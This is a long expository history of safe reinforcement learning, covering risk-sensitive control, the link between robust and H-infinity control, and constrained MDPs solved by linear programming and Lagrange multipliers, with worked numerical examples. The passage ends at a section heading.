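# A history of safe reinforcement learning, from risk-sensitive control to deep learning benchmarks

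## Control, reinforcement learning and what "safe" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to avoid doing harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as maximizing cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Safety during training is a different and harder problem than safety during deployment. A drone controller should not crash the drone in either case, but while it is still learning to fly, it does not yet have information about what causes crashes.

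Work on both problems came from control engineering, operations research, real-time software engineering, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and machine learning. These fields often used different words for the same things, so this section starts with the vocabulary.

### The Markov decision process

Most of the work uses one model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics P(s′ | s, a) that give the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a drone, the state might hold position, velocity and tilt, the actions would be motor thrusts, and the dynamics would combine the laws of flight with the effects of wind.

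A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Running a policy produces a series of rewards, and their discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Because the dynamics involve chance, the return differs from run to run, and the usual objective is its average, the expected return J(π). *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this objective risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean of the return and ignores the rest of the distribution, including the variance.

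Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. On the ledge, it receives a reward of 10 with probability 0.98, but with probability 0.02 it falls and receives −90. The detour always gives a reward of 7. This is an MDP with one starting state and two actions, and the run ends after a single choice, so discounting has no effect. The expected return of the ledge is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 9.8 − 1.8 = 8, against 7 for the detour. A learner that maximizes expected return therefore takes the ledge, which is the right choice by the risk-neutral standard.

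An average can also mislead when a failure is permanent. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone permanently destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected value is a poor objective for a single agent with a long working life.

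The delivery robot example supports a narrower conclusion than that. If the return covers the whole series of trips, and the robot earns nothing after it is destroyed, then the expected total is higher on the safe route for any working life of 23 trips or more. The error was averaging one trip at a time. The coin-toss game is the better argument. A player's wealth grows by 50 percent on heads and shrinks by 40 percent on tails, so expected wealth rises 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost every player's wealth drifts towards zero while a few very lucky players raise the average.

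### Two ways into the same task

The dynamics of an MDP may be known, partly known or unknown, and this is roughly what separates control engineering from reinforcement learning. Control engineers start from a model and a requirement, whereas reinforcement learning researchers start from a reward and experience.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields' notations. Control engineers usually write the next state as f(s, a) + η, where f comes from physics and η is an outside disturbance. Reinforcement learning researchers write it as a random draw from p(· | s, a), and often can learn about p only by acting and observing the results. Control minimizes a cost and reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, but these objectives differ only in sign.

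Reinforcement learning and control differ more in their habits than in their notation. Vernade and colleagues illustrate this with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. A reinforcement learning researcher rewards distance or speed and lets the algorithm try torques until the robot runs, without specifying a gait. A control engineer approximates each joint as a damped second-order linear system, puts whatever the approximation misses into a disturbance term, chooses the joint angles the robot should follow over time, and designs a controller that tracks them. The engineer can then prove properties of the tracking error, provided the assumptions hold, while the researcher may well get a faster robot but has no proof of how it will behave.

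Vernade and colleagues trace this to where the two fields developed. Reinforcement learning developed mostly in simulators, where a program can fail a million times without doing damage and success is measured by benchmark scores. Control developed on physical plants, so its researchers want a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety, and treat optimality as secondary. The contrast is a broad one, and they add that the boundary is blurring. It was sharper in 2018, when Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, called the two communities "practically disjoint" even though he defined reinforcement learning as the same problem, optimal control with unknown dynamics.

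Recht also showed how a small learning error can become a safety failure. His example was an idealized data centre with three heat sources, each of which leaks some heat to its neighbours and, if left alone, warms by about 1 percent per step, a growth factor of 1.01. If a learner estimates 0.99 for one source, that source appears to cool by itself. Because Recht penalized cooling heavily, the controller then cools it too little. Controllers that treated the fitted model as exact frequently failed to stabilize the temperatures, while those that allowed for its likely error did much better. Model-free methods, which learn without building a model, did worse than either, even with far more data.

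This was a linear system with three states, a setting well suited to control theory, and Recht grants that taking a fitted model at face value seems to work quite well in industry. Still, the mechanism is general, and the effect of an error depends on whether it falls on the part of the model that keeps the system stable.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes control and reinforcement learning as one optimization problem with a model, a cost function and a set of constraints. Each of these has a part that the designer knows beforehand and a part that the system must learn from data. Control has tended to rely on the known part, which is where its guarantees come from, and reinforcement learning on the learned part.

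### Why exploration is dangerous

Without prior knowledge, a learner has to try a new action to find out whether it is better than the ones it has already tried. The simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. Another, R-max, assumes that anything unfamiliar gives the largest possible reward, so the learner seeks it out. Neither rule accounts for what might go wrong, and García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) contrasts Atari games, where this hardly matters, with a robot helicopter, which one bad choice can crash. Designers can program an emergency climb to prevent such a crash, but only if they anticipate the danger.

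Most classical guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that this assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly again after a crash. Their example of safe exploration is a novice pilot who repeatedly lifts a model helicopter barely off the ground and puts it down, staying low enough that cutting the power is harmless.

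Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn while avoiding danger. In Moldovan and Abbeel's version, a robot recalled at a random moment must be able to return to its starting state with probability at least δ. They also show that a list of forbidden states is not enough in general, because safety is a property of the policy and not of a state by itself. In one of their examples, two policies use the same action in the same state, but one meets the condition at δ = 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a trap.

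A learner with no prior knowledge can do very little, according to a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). The theorem concerns an agent that is guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually behave as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because any course of action might lead to a better reward. Every conceivable event, including the agent's destruction, therefore either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever.

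The theorem applies only to learners that rule out no computable environment in advance, and an engineer with a rough model of a helicopter has already ruled out many. It is therefore best read as an argument for prior knowledge, such as a model, a demonstration or a trusted backup. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

Control engineers face a milder form of the same conflict. To identify unknown parameters accurately, a controller generally has to disturb the system enough to produce informative data, a condition called persistent excitation, but this makes the system harder to hold steady. Vernade and colleagues note that many adaptive controllers avoid the conflict by learning only what the task requires. Such controllers can track a target well without ever finding the true parameters.

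### Five meanings of "safe"

Researchers in these fields have used "safe" for at least five different properties, and a policy can have one and lack another.

Low risk in the return is the meaning of "safe" closest to economics. Two policies may have the same expected return even though one has much worse bad outcomes. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, list objectives that account for this difference, including a penalty on variance, a quantile of the outcomes, and the average of the worst outcomes. The most extreme objective considers only the worst case and ignores probabilities. An objective that weighs the spread or tail of the outcomes along with their average is called a risk-sensitive criterion. All of these objectives assume that someone has already put the harm on the same scale as the reward, as with the −90 for the fall.

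A limit on expected cost removes the need for that exchange rate. The designer defines a separate cost c(s, a), such as one unit for each step spent too close to a person, and seeks the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha and colleagues call it the prevalent formalism of recent years. The constraint is weaker than it sounds because it again applies to an average. With d = 1, it allows a policy that incurs one unit in every run, but also one that incurs a hundred units in one run out of a hundred. Brunke and colleagues put expected-cost limits in the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a method encourages constraint satisfaction without guaranteeing it.

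One can instead limit the probability of failure, either at each time step or over a whole run. Brunke and colleagues' middle level requires each constraint to hold with some probability p at each time step. If p is 0.999 and failures at different steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps still has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. The stricter version, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call a joint chance constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limits the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any time during the run. This constraint is hard to optimize directly, so a common method limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which the probability of failure can never exceed. The substitute is stricter than the original constraint, because a run with fifty unsafe steps is one failure but counts fifty times in the expected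 number.

A hard constraint forbids the system from ever entering certain states, at any step of any run. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must never exceed its torque limit, because doing so even once may ruin the hardware. Proving that a system satisfies a hard constraint requires equally strong assumptions, typically a model and a known bound on the disturbances. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, nobody can promise that a drone will stay inside its corridor. Refusing the last step into the forbidden region is not enough, because by then the system may have no way back. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a skier who avoids going down into a valley that has no lift, since the descent may be pleasant but the skier could not get back up.

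Stability is the oldest requirement in control engineering and has no obvious counterpart in the reward. A system is stable around a target state if it stays nearby whenever it starts nearby, and asymptotically stable if it also converges to the target. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Brunke and colleagues count stability among the safety constraints, but it doesn't guarantee that a system avoids forbidden states, since a stable controller can overshoot through one on its way to the target. Avoiding forbidden states doesn't guarantee stability either, because the system can still wander indefinitely without settling.

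### The strands by date

The strands below overlap in time and often developed without reference to one another. Most dates for early work in reinforcement learning come from García and Fernández, and most dates after 2014 come from Wachi and colleagues.

- 1960s to 1990s: constrained Markov decision processes in operations research, with Altman's standard monograph in 1999.
- 1972: Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion, a risk-sensitive objective for MDPs.
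- 1990s: the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted backup controller takes over from an untrusted one.
- 1994 to 2012: risk in reinforcement learning, from Heger's worst-case learning (1994) through Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) and Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) to Moldovan and Abbeel.
- 2000 to 2002: Perkins and Barto's reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions.
- From 2013: learning-based control, including the safe exploration method SafeOpt (2015).
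- 2014 and 2015: the first broad surveys of the field.
- From 2015: shields, which check a learner's actions against a formal specification; the best-known paper dates from 2018.
- From 2015: neural-network policies under cost limits, with constrained policy optimization in 2017.
- From 2017: neural networks as Lyapunov functions, and methods for verifying them.
- From 2017: shared benchmarks for deep safe reinforcement learning, among them the suite of Ray and colleagues in 2019.

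## Risk-sensitive and robust control, 1972 to the 1990s

A robot that maximizes expected return walks the ledge, because the expected return is 8 there and 7 on the safer route. If its owner would rather give up a point on average than risk the fall, the robot needs a different objective. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) provided one for MDPs and gave the field its name. Authors still often use "risk-sensitive" to mean Howard and Matheson's criterion in particular, according to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023).

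### The exponential criterion

The certain equivalent of a gamble is the sure reward that a decision-maker would accept in its place. Howard and Matheson assumed that adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certain equivalent by exactly that amount. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. The linear one leads back to expected return, and the exponential one gives

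CE(R) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)],

where R is the return, log is the natural logarithm and θ is a constant called the risk sensitivity. A positive θ means risk aversion and a negative one risk seeking. As θ approaches zero, the certain equivalent approaches the expected return.

A short expansion shows what θ does when it is small. Write m for the expected return. Since exp(−θR) is roughly 1 − θR + θ²R²/2, its average is roughly 1 − θm + θ²E[R²]/2. Applying log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 and dropping higher powers of θ gives −θm + (θ²/2)(E[R²] − m²), and the last bracket is the variance. Division by −θ leaves

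CE(R) ≈ m − (θ/2) Var(R).

For the ledge at θ = 0.005, the average of exp(−θR) is 0.98 × e^(−0.05) + 0.02 × e^(0.45) = 0.9636, so the ledge is worth about 7.42. At θ = 0.01 it is worth 6.62. The detour has a certain return, so it is worth 7 at any θ. The preferred route therefore changes from the ledge to the detour at a θ of about 0.0078.

The variance of the ledge is 196, so the approximation gives 7.51 and 7.02 for the same two values of θ. At θ = 0.01, someone who used the approximation would still take the ledge. García and Fernández object that all exponential methods equate risk with variance, when a policy with small variance can still be dangerous. This is true of the approximation but not of the full criterion, which also includes the higher moments, where a rare, very large loss shows up.

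Subtracting a multiple of the variance directly might look simpler. However, the variance of a whole run does not break up into steps that can be optimized one at a time, whereas the exponential of a sum is a product. Let Uₙ(s) be the smallest achievable average of exp(−θR) with n steps left, starting from U₀ = 1. For positive θ and no discounting, value iteration computes

Uₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ r(s, a)) Uₙ(s′),

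with the sum running over next states s′. This is the usual backward recursion with multiplication by exp(−θr) where the risk-neutral version adds r.

For runs without end, Howard and Matheson used policy iteration. Under a fixed policy, each step multiplies the vector U by a matrix with entries P(s′ | s) exp(−θr), so in the long run U changes by a constant factor λ per step, the largest eigenvalue of that matrix. The policy then earns a certain equivalent gain of g = −(1/θ) log λ per step. The evaluation stage solves

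exp(−θ(g + v(s))) = Σ P(s′ | s) exp(−θ(r + v(s′)))

for g and for the relative values v(s), with v fixed at zero in one reference state. The improvement stage picks, in every state, the action with the highest −(1/θ) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−θ(r + v(s′))), and the two stages alternate until the policy stops changing. If the robot went back to the start after every crossing of the ledge, λ would be 0.936 at θ = 0.01 and the gain 6.62 per crossing.

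The method had two limits that matter for safety. First, according to Biswas and Borkar's *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (2023), Howard and Matheson assumed that under every stationary policy each state can be reached from every other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because it cannot return to flight afterwards. Second, the assumption about certain equivalents makes attitude to risk independent of what the decision-maker already has. A robot would judge the same gamble alike with a full battery or a nearly empty one, unless the modeller builds the difference into the states and rewards. The benefit of this second assumption is that the controller does not have to remember how much reward it has collected.

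Sign conventions vary in this literature. Here positive θ means risk aversion for costs as well, so given a cost C, the controller minimizes (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]. The control theorist Peter Whittle used the opposite sign, and so do some economists, who adopted the criterion from control theory. In QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, for example, negative values of the parameter σ mean extra risk aversion. García and Fernández contradict themselves, and their formula is a safer guide than their definition. The definition makes a positive parameter β risk-averse, but the formula, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], expands to the mean *plus* β/2 times the variance, so negative β is risk-averse, as they say in the text beneath it.

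### Noise as an opponent

Control engineers arrived at the same exponential criterion by studying linear systems. In the standard problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. The best action is then a linear function of the state, and its formula does not depend on the strength of the noise, a property called certainty equivalence. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, put the quadratic cost inside an exponential. The best controller was still linear, but it depended on the covariance of the noise.

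One step in one dimension is enough to see why. Let the next state be x′ = x + u + w, where u is the action and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², and let the cost be u² + x′². Minimizing expected cost gives u = −x/2 for every σ. Under the exponential criterion, averaging over w turns the objective into

u² + (x + u)² / (1 − 2θσ²),

plus a term that does not involve u. The best action is now u = −x/(2 − 2θσ²). With θσ² = 0.25 the controller corrects two thirds of the deviation instead of half, and it corrects more as the noise grows.

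The same controller also solves a deterministic game. Suppose an opponent sees u and then picks w to maximize u² + x′² − w²/(2θσ²), where the last term penalizes large disturbances. Substituting the opponent's best reply gives exactly the objective above. Jacobson proved this equivalence for linear systems that evolve over time. A risk-averse controller corresponds to a noncooperative game, in which the player who picks the disturbance works against the controller, and a risk-seeking one corresponds to a cooperative game, in which that player helps.

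Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalized this work and included controllers that have to estimate the state. In ordinary linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, an engineer can separately design a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a controller that treats the estimate as exact (certainty equivalence). Whittle showed that modified versions of this separation and of certainty equivalence still hold in the risk-sensitive problem, but the filter's estimate now depends on the cost function as well as on the noise.

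Risk aversion cannot grow without limit in such systems. In the one-step example, the denominator 1 − 2θσ² reaches zero when θσ² reaches 1/2, and the average of exp(θC) becomes infinite whatever the controller does. Whittle came to call this point "neurotic breakdown". In terms of the game, the opponent is penalised so little for disturbances that no action keeps the damage finite, and the criterion can no longer rank controllers. The ledge has no such point, because its worst outcome is −90. Its certain equivalent falls towards −90 as θ grows, and is about −51 when θ = 0.1.

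### From missing margins to H-infinity control

Meanwhile, LQG control was having problems in practice, notably in design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine. The theory optimizes performance for a given model, but engineers also want to know the margins, meaning how far the real system can depart from the model before the loop becomes unstable. When the controller measures the whole state exactly, linear-quadratic design guarantees that the loop stays stable even if the effect of the control signal falls to half its assumed strength or rises without limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that this guarantee is lost when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

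Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. With moderate cost weights and noise, an actuator only about 6 percent stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. Raising both the weight on state errors and the assumed noise level shrinks this margin towards zero. A controller can therefore be optimal for its model and still fail on a system almost identical to it, as also happened forty years later in Recht's data centre.

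In the 1980s control theorists answered by designing for the worst disturbance. They dropped the probability distribution of the disturbance w and asked for a bound on the errors z that the designer cares about. Starting from rest, and for every disturbance of finite energy, the loop should satisfy

Σ |z|² ≤ L² Σ |w|².

The smallest L for which this holds is the H-infinity norm of the loop. The bound also covers errors in the model, since an engineer can treat the unmodelled part as a source of disturbances driven by z. If that part amplifies signals by less than 1/L, the loop stays stable, which is the kind of guarantee Doyle had shown to be missing.

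In general, many controllers meet the bound for a given L. Keith Glover and John Doyle's 1988 paper, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound*, describes all of them using two Riccati equations, the quadratic matrix equations also used to solve LQG problems. Their companion chapter, *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers* (1988), proves that the controller in this family that maximizes a certain entropy integral is the steady-state risk-sensitive controller. When the noise has unit variance, the two parameters are related by θ = 1/(2L²).

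A tighter bound L therefore means a larger θ, and the smallest L that any controller can achieve corresponds to Whittle's breakdown. With σ = 1, the one-step example breaks down at θ = 1/2, which gives L = 1, and a system that starts at rest indeed cannot keep the cost below w². For the general linear case, Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis showed in *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* (1989) that a suitable controller exists if and only if the stabilizing solutions of both Riccati equations are positive definite and every eigenvalue of their product is below L² in absolute value.

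In Howard and Matheson's work, θ expressed a preference about risk, which someone had to elicit. Glover and Doyle's result gave θ an engineering meaning, because a designer could now choose it by deciding how much model error the control loop had to withstand.

### The duality beyond linear systems

The link between risk aversion and an opponent does not depend on linear dynamics or Gaussian noise. For any bounded return R with distribution P, and any θ > 0,

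−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) }.

Here an adversary replaces P with another distribution Q to lower the expected return, but incurs a penalty that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P). This divergence is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. To prove the identity, let Q* be P with each outcome reweighted in proportion to exp(−θR). Some algebra shows that the expression in braces equals the left-hand side plus (1/θ) KL(Q‖Q*), which is never negative and is zero at Q = Q*.

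For the ledge at θ = 0.01, the adversary raises the chance of a fall from 2 percent to about 5.3 percent. The expected return drops to 4.74, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.88 gives the 6.62 found earlier. A robot that maximizes the certain equivalent therefore behaves as if the chance of a fall were about two and a half times its estimate. At θ = 0.1, the adversary makes the fall almost certain. Wang and Chapman place risk-averse control between the risk-neutral and worst-case approaches, and the exponential criterion covers the range between them by varying a single parameter, θ.

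This protects against wrong probabilities, but only for outcomes that have positive probability under P. If an outcome has probability zero under P, the divergence is infinite for any Q that gives it positive probability, so the adversary can never use it. A risk-averse planner whose model contains no gusts of wind will not prepare for gusts at any value of θ, so somebody still has to list the things that can happen.

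Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, extended the connection between robust and risk-sensitive control to systems with finitely many states, the kind that most early reinforcement learning used. In their robust problem, disturbances of set magnitudes can move the system into a state other than the one the model predicts. The controller must keep total cost below a constant times the total magnitude of the disturbances, allowing for uncertainty about the starting state. In the matching random problem, larger disturbances are exponentially less likely. They showed that the risk-sensitive solution of the random problem converges to the solution of the robust problem, posed as a game, as the noise shrinks to zero.

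Reinforcement learning researchers seem to have been late to take up the equivalence between risk-sensitive and robust MDPs. García and Fernández cite two papers from 2012 for it, one by Osogami and one by Moldovan and Abbeel, although the linear version had been in the control literature since 1973.

### Why discounting gets in the way

Howard and Matheson did not discount rewards over an infinite horizon, but most reinforcement learning does. With a discount factor γ, the criterion involves exp(−θ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)). After the first reward, the remaining factor is exp(−θγ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)), which gives the same problem with θγ in place of θ. After t steps, the effective risk sensitivity is θγᵗ. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues credit this observation to Jaquette, who concluded that the best policy may have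 to change with time even when the model does not.

Suppose the robot chooses between the ledge and the detour at every step, and a fall loses it 90 points but does not end the run. Take θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. At steps 0, 1 and 2 the effective sensitivity is 0.01, 0.009 and 0.0081, all above the switching point of 0.0078, so the robot takes the detour. At step 3 it drops to 0.0073, and from then on the robot always takes the ledge. The ledge is as dangerous as before, but discounting has shrunk the later gambles, and under this criterion a small gamble calls for less caution than a large one. An economist may find that reasonable, but a safety engineer is unlikely to want a robot that becomes less cautious with every step just because later rewards and losses are discounted.

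Learning algorithms had practical difficulties with the exponential criterion. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, stores one value for each state-action pair and updates it from experience. Under this criterion, the correct value also depends on the time step, so one table is not enough. García and Fernández cite time-dependent policies and the lack of model-free algorithms as main reasons why so little reinforcement learning used the criterion. Borkar began to develop such algorithms in 2001. The criterion is also hard to estimate from samples when θ is large. At θ = 0.1, the 2 percent of runs that end in a fall contribute 99.8 percent of the average of exp(−θR), so a learner that has not yet fallen has almost no information about that average.

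In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder get around the time dependence by turning the discounted problem into an ordinary MDP with a larger state space, which holds the extra information needed to choose an action. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat a recursive version, which applies the certain equivalent at each step to the value of the next state. This restores policies that do not change with time, but it changes the objective, whose value is generally no longer the certain equivalent of the total return.

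Work on these problems continues. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave methods for the discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, which they believe are the first to have explicit stopping rules. The resulting policies change with time only during the first N steps, and N grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. These methods need a known model. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) returns to Jacobson's linear systems and lets the controller randomize its actions to explore.

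## Constrained Markov decision processes, from the 1960s to the first learning algorithms

The owner of the robot on the ledge may find it easier to require that it fall at most once in a hundred crossings than to assign a fall a value of −90. By the 1960s, operations researchers could handle such a requirement by writing it as a limit on an expected cost and solving the problem with linear programming, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

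### From policies to frequencies

According to *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2013), d'Epenoux, de Ghellinck and Manne first wrote MDPs as linear programs, in three separate papers of 1960. Linear programming was one of several methods for solving an ordinary MDP, but it made side constraints easy to add, since each is just one more row in the program. Derman and Klein (1965) pointed out in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* that such constraints are difficult for dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards from the values of later states. The control theorists Kushner and Kleinman derived similar linear programs at about the same time and noted that these could include limits resembling constraints on the state.

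Cyrus Derman devoted a chapter of a 1970 book to constrained problems, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point of the subject. When Kallenberg published *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* in 1983, linear programming was still the only technique he knew of for MDPs with additional constraints.

The method searches over frequencies instead of policies. For a given policy, let

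x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted number of times that the system is in state s and takes action a. This table of numbers is the policy's occupation measure. The expected return is then Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and the expected cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), with both sums running over all state-action pairs. Both are linear in x, although neither is linear in the policy.

Not every table of numbers comes from a policy. If p(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, the frequencies must satisfy, for every state s′,

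Σₐ x(s′, a) = p(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s, a). The left side is the discounted number of visits to s′. The right side accounts for them: the system either starts in s′ or arrives there from some other visit. These are the flow constraints. The linear program maximizes Σ r x subject to the flow constraints, the limit Σ c x ≤ d, and x ≥ 0.

Given a solution x, the policy follows by division:

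π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

In states where the denominator is zero, the policy can take any action, because it never visits them. Substituting the policy into the flow constraints shows that it produces the frequencies x. When γ is below 1, the constraints then have exactly one solution for the visits to each state, and the visits given by x are that solution. The frequencies of a policy that remembers its whole history also satisfy the flow constraints, so no such policy can do better than the best one found this way.

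For the ledge, the program has two variables, the probability x₁ of taking the ledge and the probability x₂ of taking the detour, and one flow constraint, which makes them add up to 1. A fall has a cost of 1, and d = 0.01. A run contains at most one fall, so the expected cost is the probability of falling. The program maximizes 8x₁ + 7x₂ subject to 0.02x₁ ≤ 0.01, which gives x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. The robot takes the ledge half the time and earns 7.5 on average.

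When the objective is a long-run average, the starting probabilities drop out, γ becomes 1 and the frequencies add up to 1. Recovering the policy by division then works if every policy leads to a single set of states that the system keeps revisiting (the unichain case). It can fail when the system can settle permanently in different sets of states. In one of Kallenberg's examples, a system in state 3 can stay there or move to state 2, which it can never leave. Each step in state 2 earns one point, but the expected long-run share of time spent there cannot exceed one half. The best plan moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never again, which brings the share to exactly one half. A policy that uses the same rule at every step cannot do this, because any positive probability of moving would eventually take every run to state 2 and break the limit. The rule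 therefore has to forbid the move, and the share stays at 7/16.

The exception matters for safety because a wreck is also a state the system can never leave. With discounting, however, an optimal policy that does not change with time always exists if any policy meets the limits.

### What networks needed

Telephone networks once carried calls that all needed the same resources and quality. Later networks mixed voice, video and data, and Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes how each type had its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput. Under the ATM standard (asynchronous transfer mode), a user could agree a contract with the network that guaranteed such bounds as long as the user kept to an agreed sending pattern. Such a contract set limits without specifying how to trade a late packet against a lost one, so the operator had to carry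 as much traffic as possible within those limits.

Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, solved a problem of this form with a single limit on average delay. Sending more packets raises both throughput and delay. Lazar showed that the best control is a window, where the source sends at full rate until L packets are unacknowledged, then waits.

The simplest case shows how the delay limit determines L. In this case, the network behaves like one server that handles a packet per time unit on average, with random service times, and the source sends packets at random at the same average rate. With a window of L, the number of packets in the network is equally likely to be anything from 0 to L. The server is idle only when that number is 0, so throughput is L/(L + 1), and the average delay is (L + 1)/2. A delay limit of 5 therefore gives L = 9 and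 a throughput of 0.9.

If the limit is 5.25, a window of 9 stays below it and a window of 10 exceeds it. The best control is therefore randomized. When nine packets are outstanding, the source sends another with a probability of about 0.47, which raises throughput to 0.905.

Limiting averages made sense for communication systems. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, point out that these systems handle very many message blocks in a short time. The average delay over a million packets is usually close to its expected value, and the network can resend a lost packet. A robot on a ledge cannot repeat its task that many times in a short period, and it cannot undo a fall.

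### A price on the constraint

Beutler and Ross, who also had computer networks in mind and mentioned limits on "the prevalence of system crashes", gave a second way to solve such problems. They put a price λ, a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. Writing C(π) for the expected cost of policy π, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, maximizing this over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which any standard method can solve. The maximum, g(λ), is at least as large as the best return within the limit, because the term subtracted from J(π) is zero or negative for any policy that respects the limit. The smallest value of g over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on that return. The difference between the two, called the duality gap, is positive in many optimization problems. It is zero here because the constrained problem is a linear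 program in x, and linear programs have no gap when they have an optimal solution. In 1998 Altman extended the result to problems with countably many states, under suitable conditions.

For the ledge,

g(λ) = max(8 − 0.02λ, 7) + 0.01λ.

While λ is below 50, the ledge is the better route and g decreases from 8 towards 7.5. Above 50, the detour is better and g increases again. The minimum is 7.5 at λ = 50, which matches the return from the linear program. The multiplier also measures how much the expected return would increase if the owner loosened the limit. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.011 would allow the ledge 55 percent of the time and add 0.05 to the expected return. The calculation therefore produces an exchange rate between falls and reward as an output, and a limit of 0.01 implies a penalty of 50 points per fall on top of the −90 already in the reward.

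To find the right λ, Beutler and Ross studied the cost of the best policy as λ rises and proved that it never increases. If the cost equals the limit at some λ, the best policy for that λ solves the constrained problem. Otherwise the cost jumps past the limit at some λ, where two deterministic policies are equally good, one with a cost above the limit and the other with a cost below it. The optimal policy chooses randomly between them at every step, with fixed probabilities.

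Changing policies during a run changes which states the system visits, so the average cost of the mixture is generally not the weighted average of the two policies' costs. But the average cost varies continuously with the bias, so some bias meets the limit exactly.

The proof assumes that the system can reach one particular state from every other state under every deterministic policy. If a helicopter can crash permanently, this assumption holds only in the useless case where every policy eventually crashes it. Beutler and Ross also assume that some policy stays strictly within the limit, which later authors call the Slater condition. Without this condition, the required Lagrange multiplier can be infinite in their setting, which allows a continuum of actions.

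### Why the best policy may toss a coin

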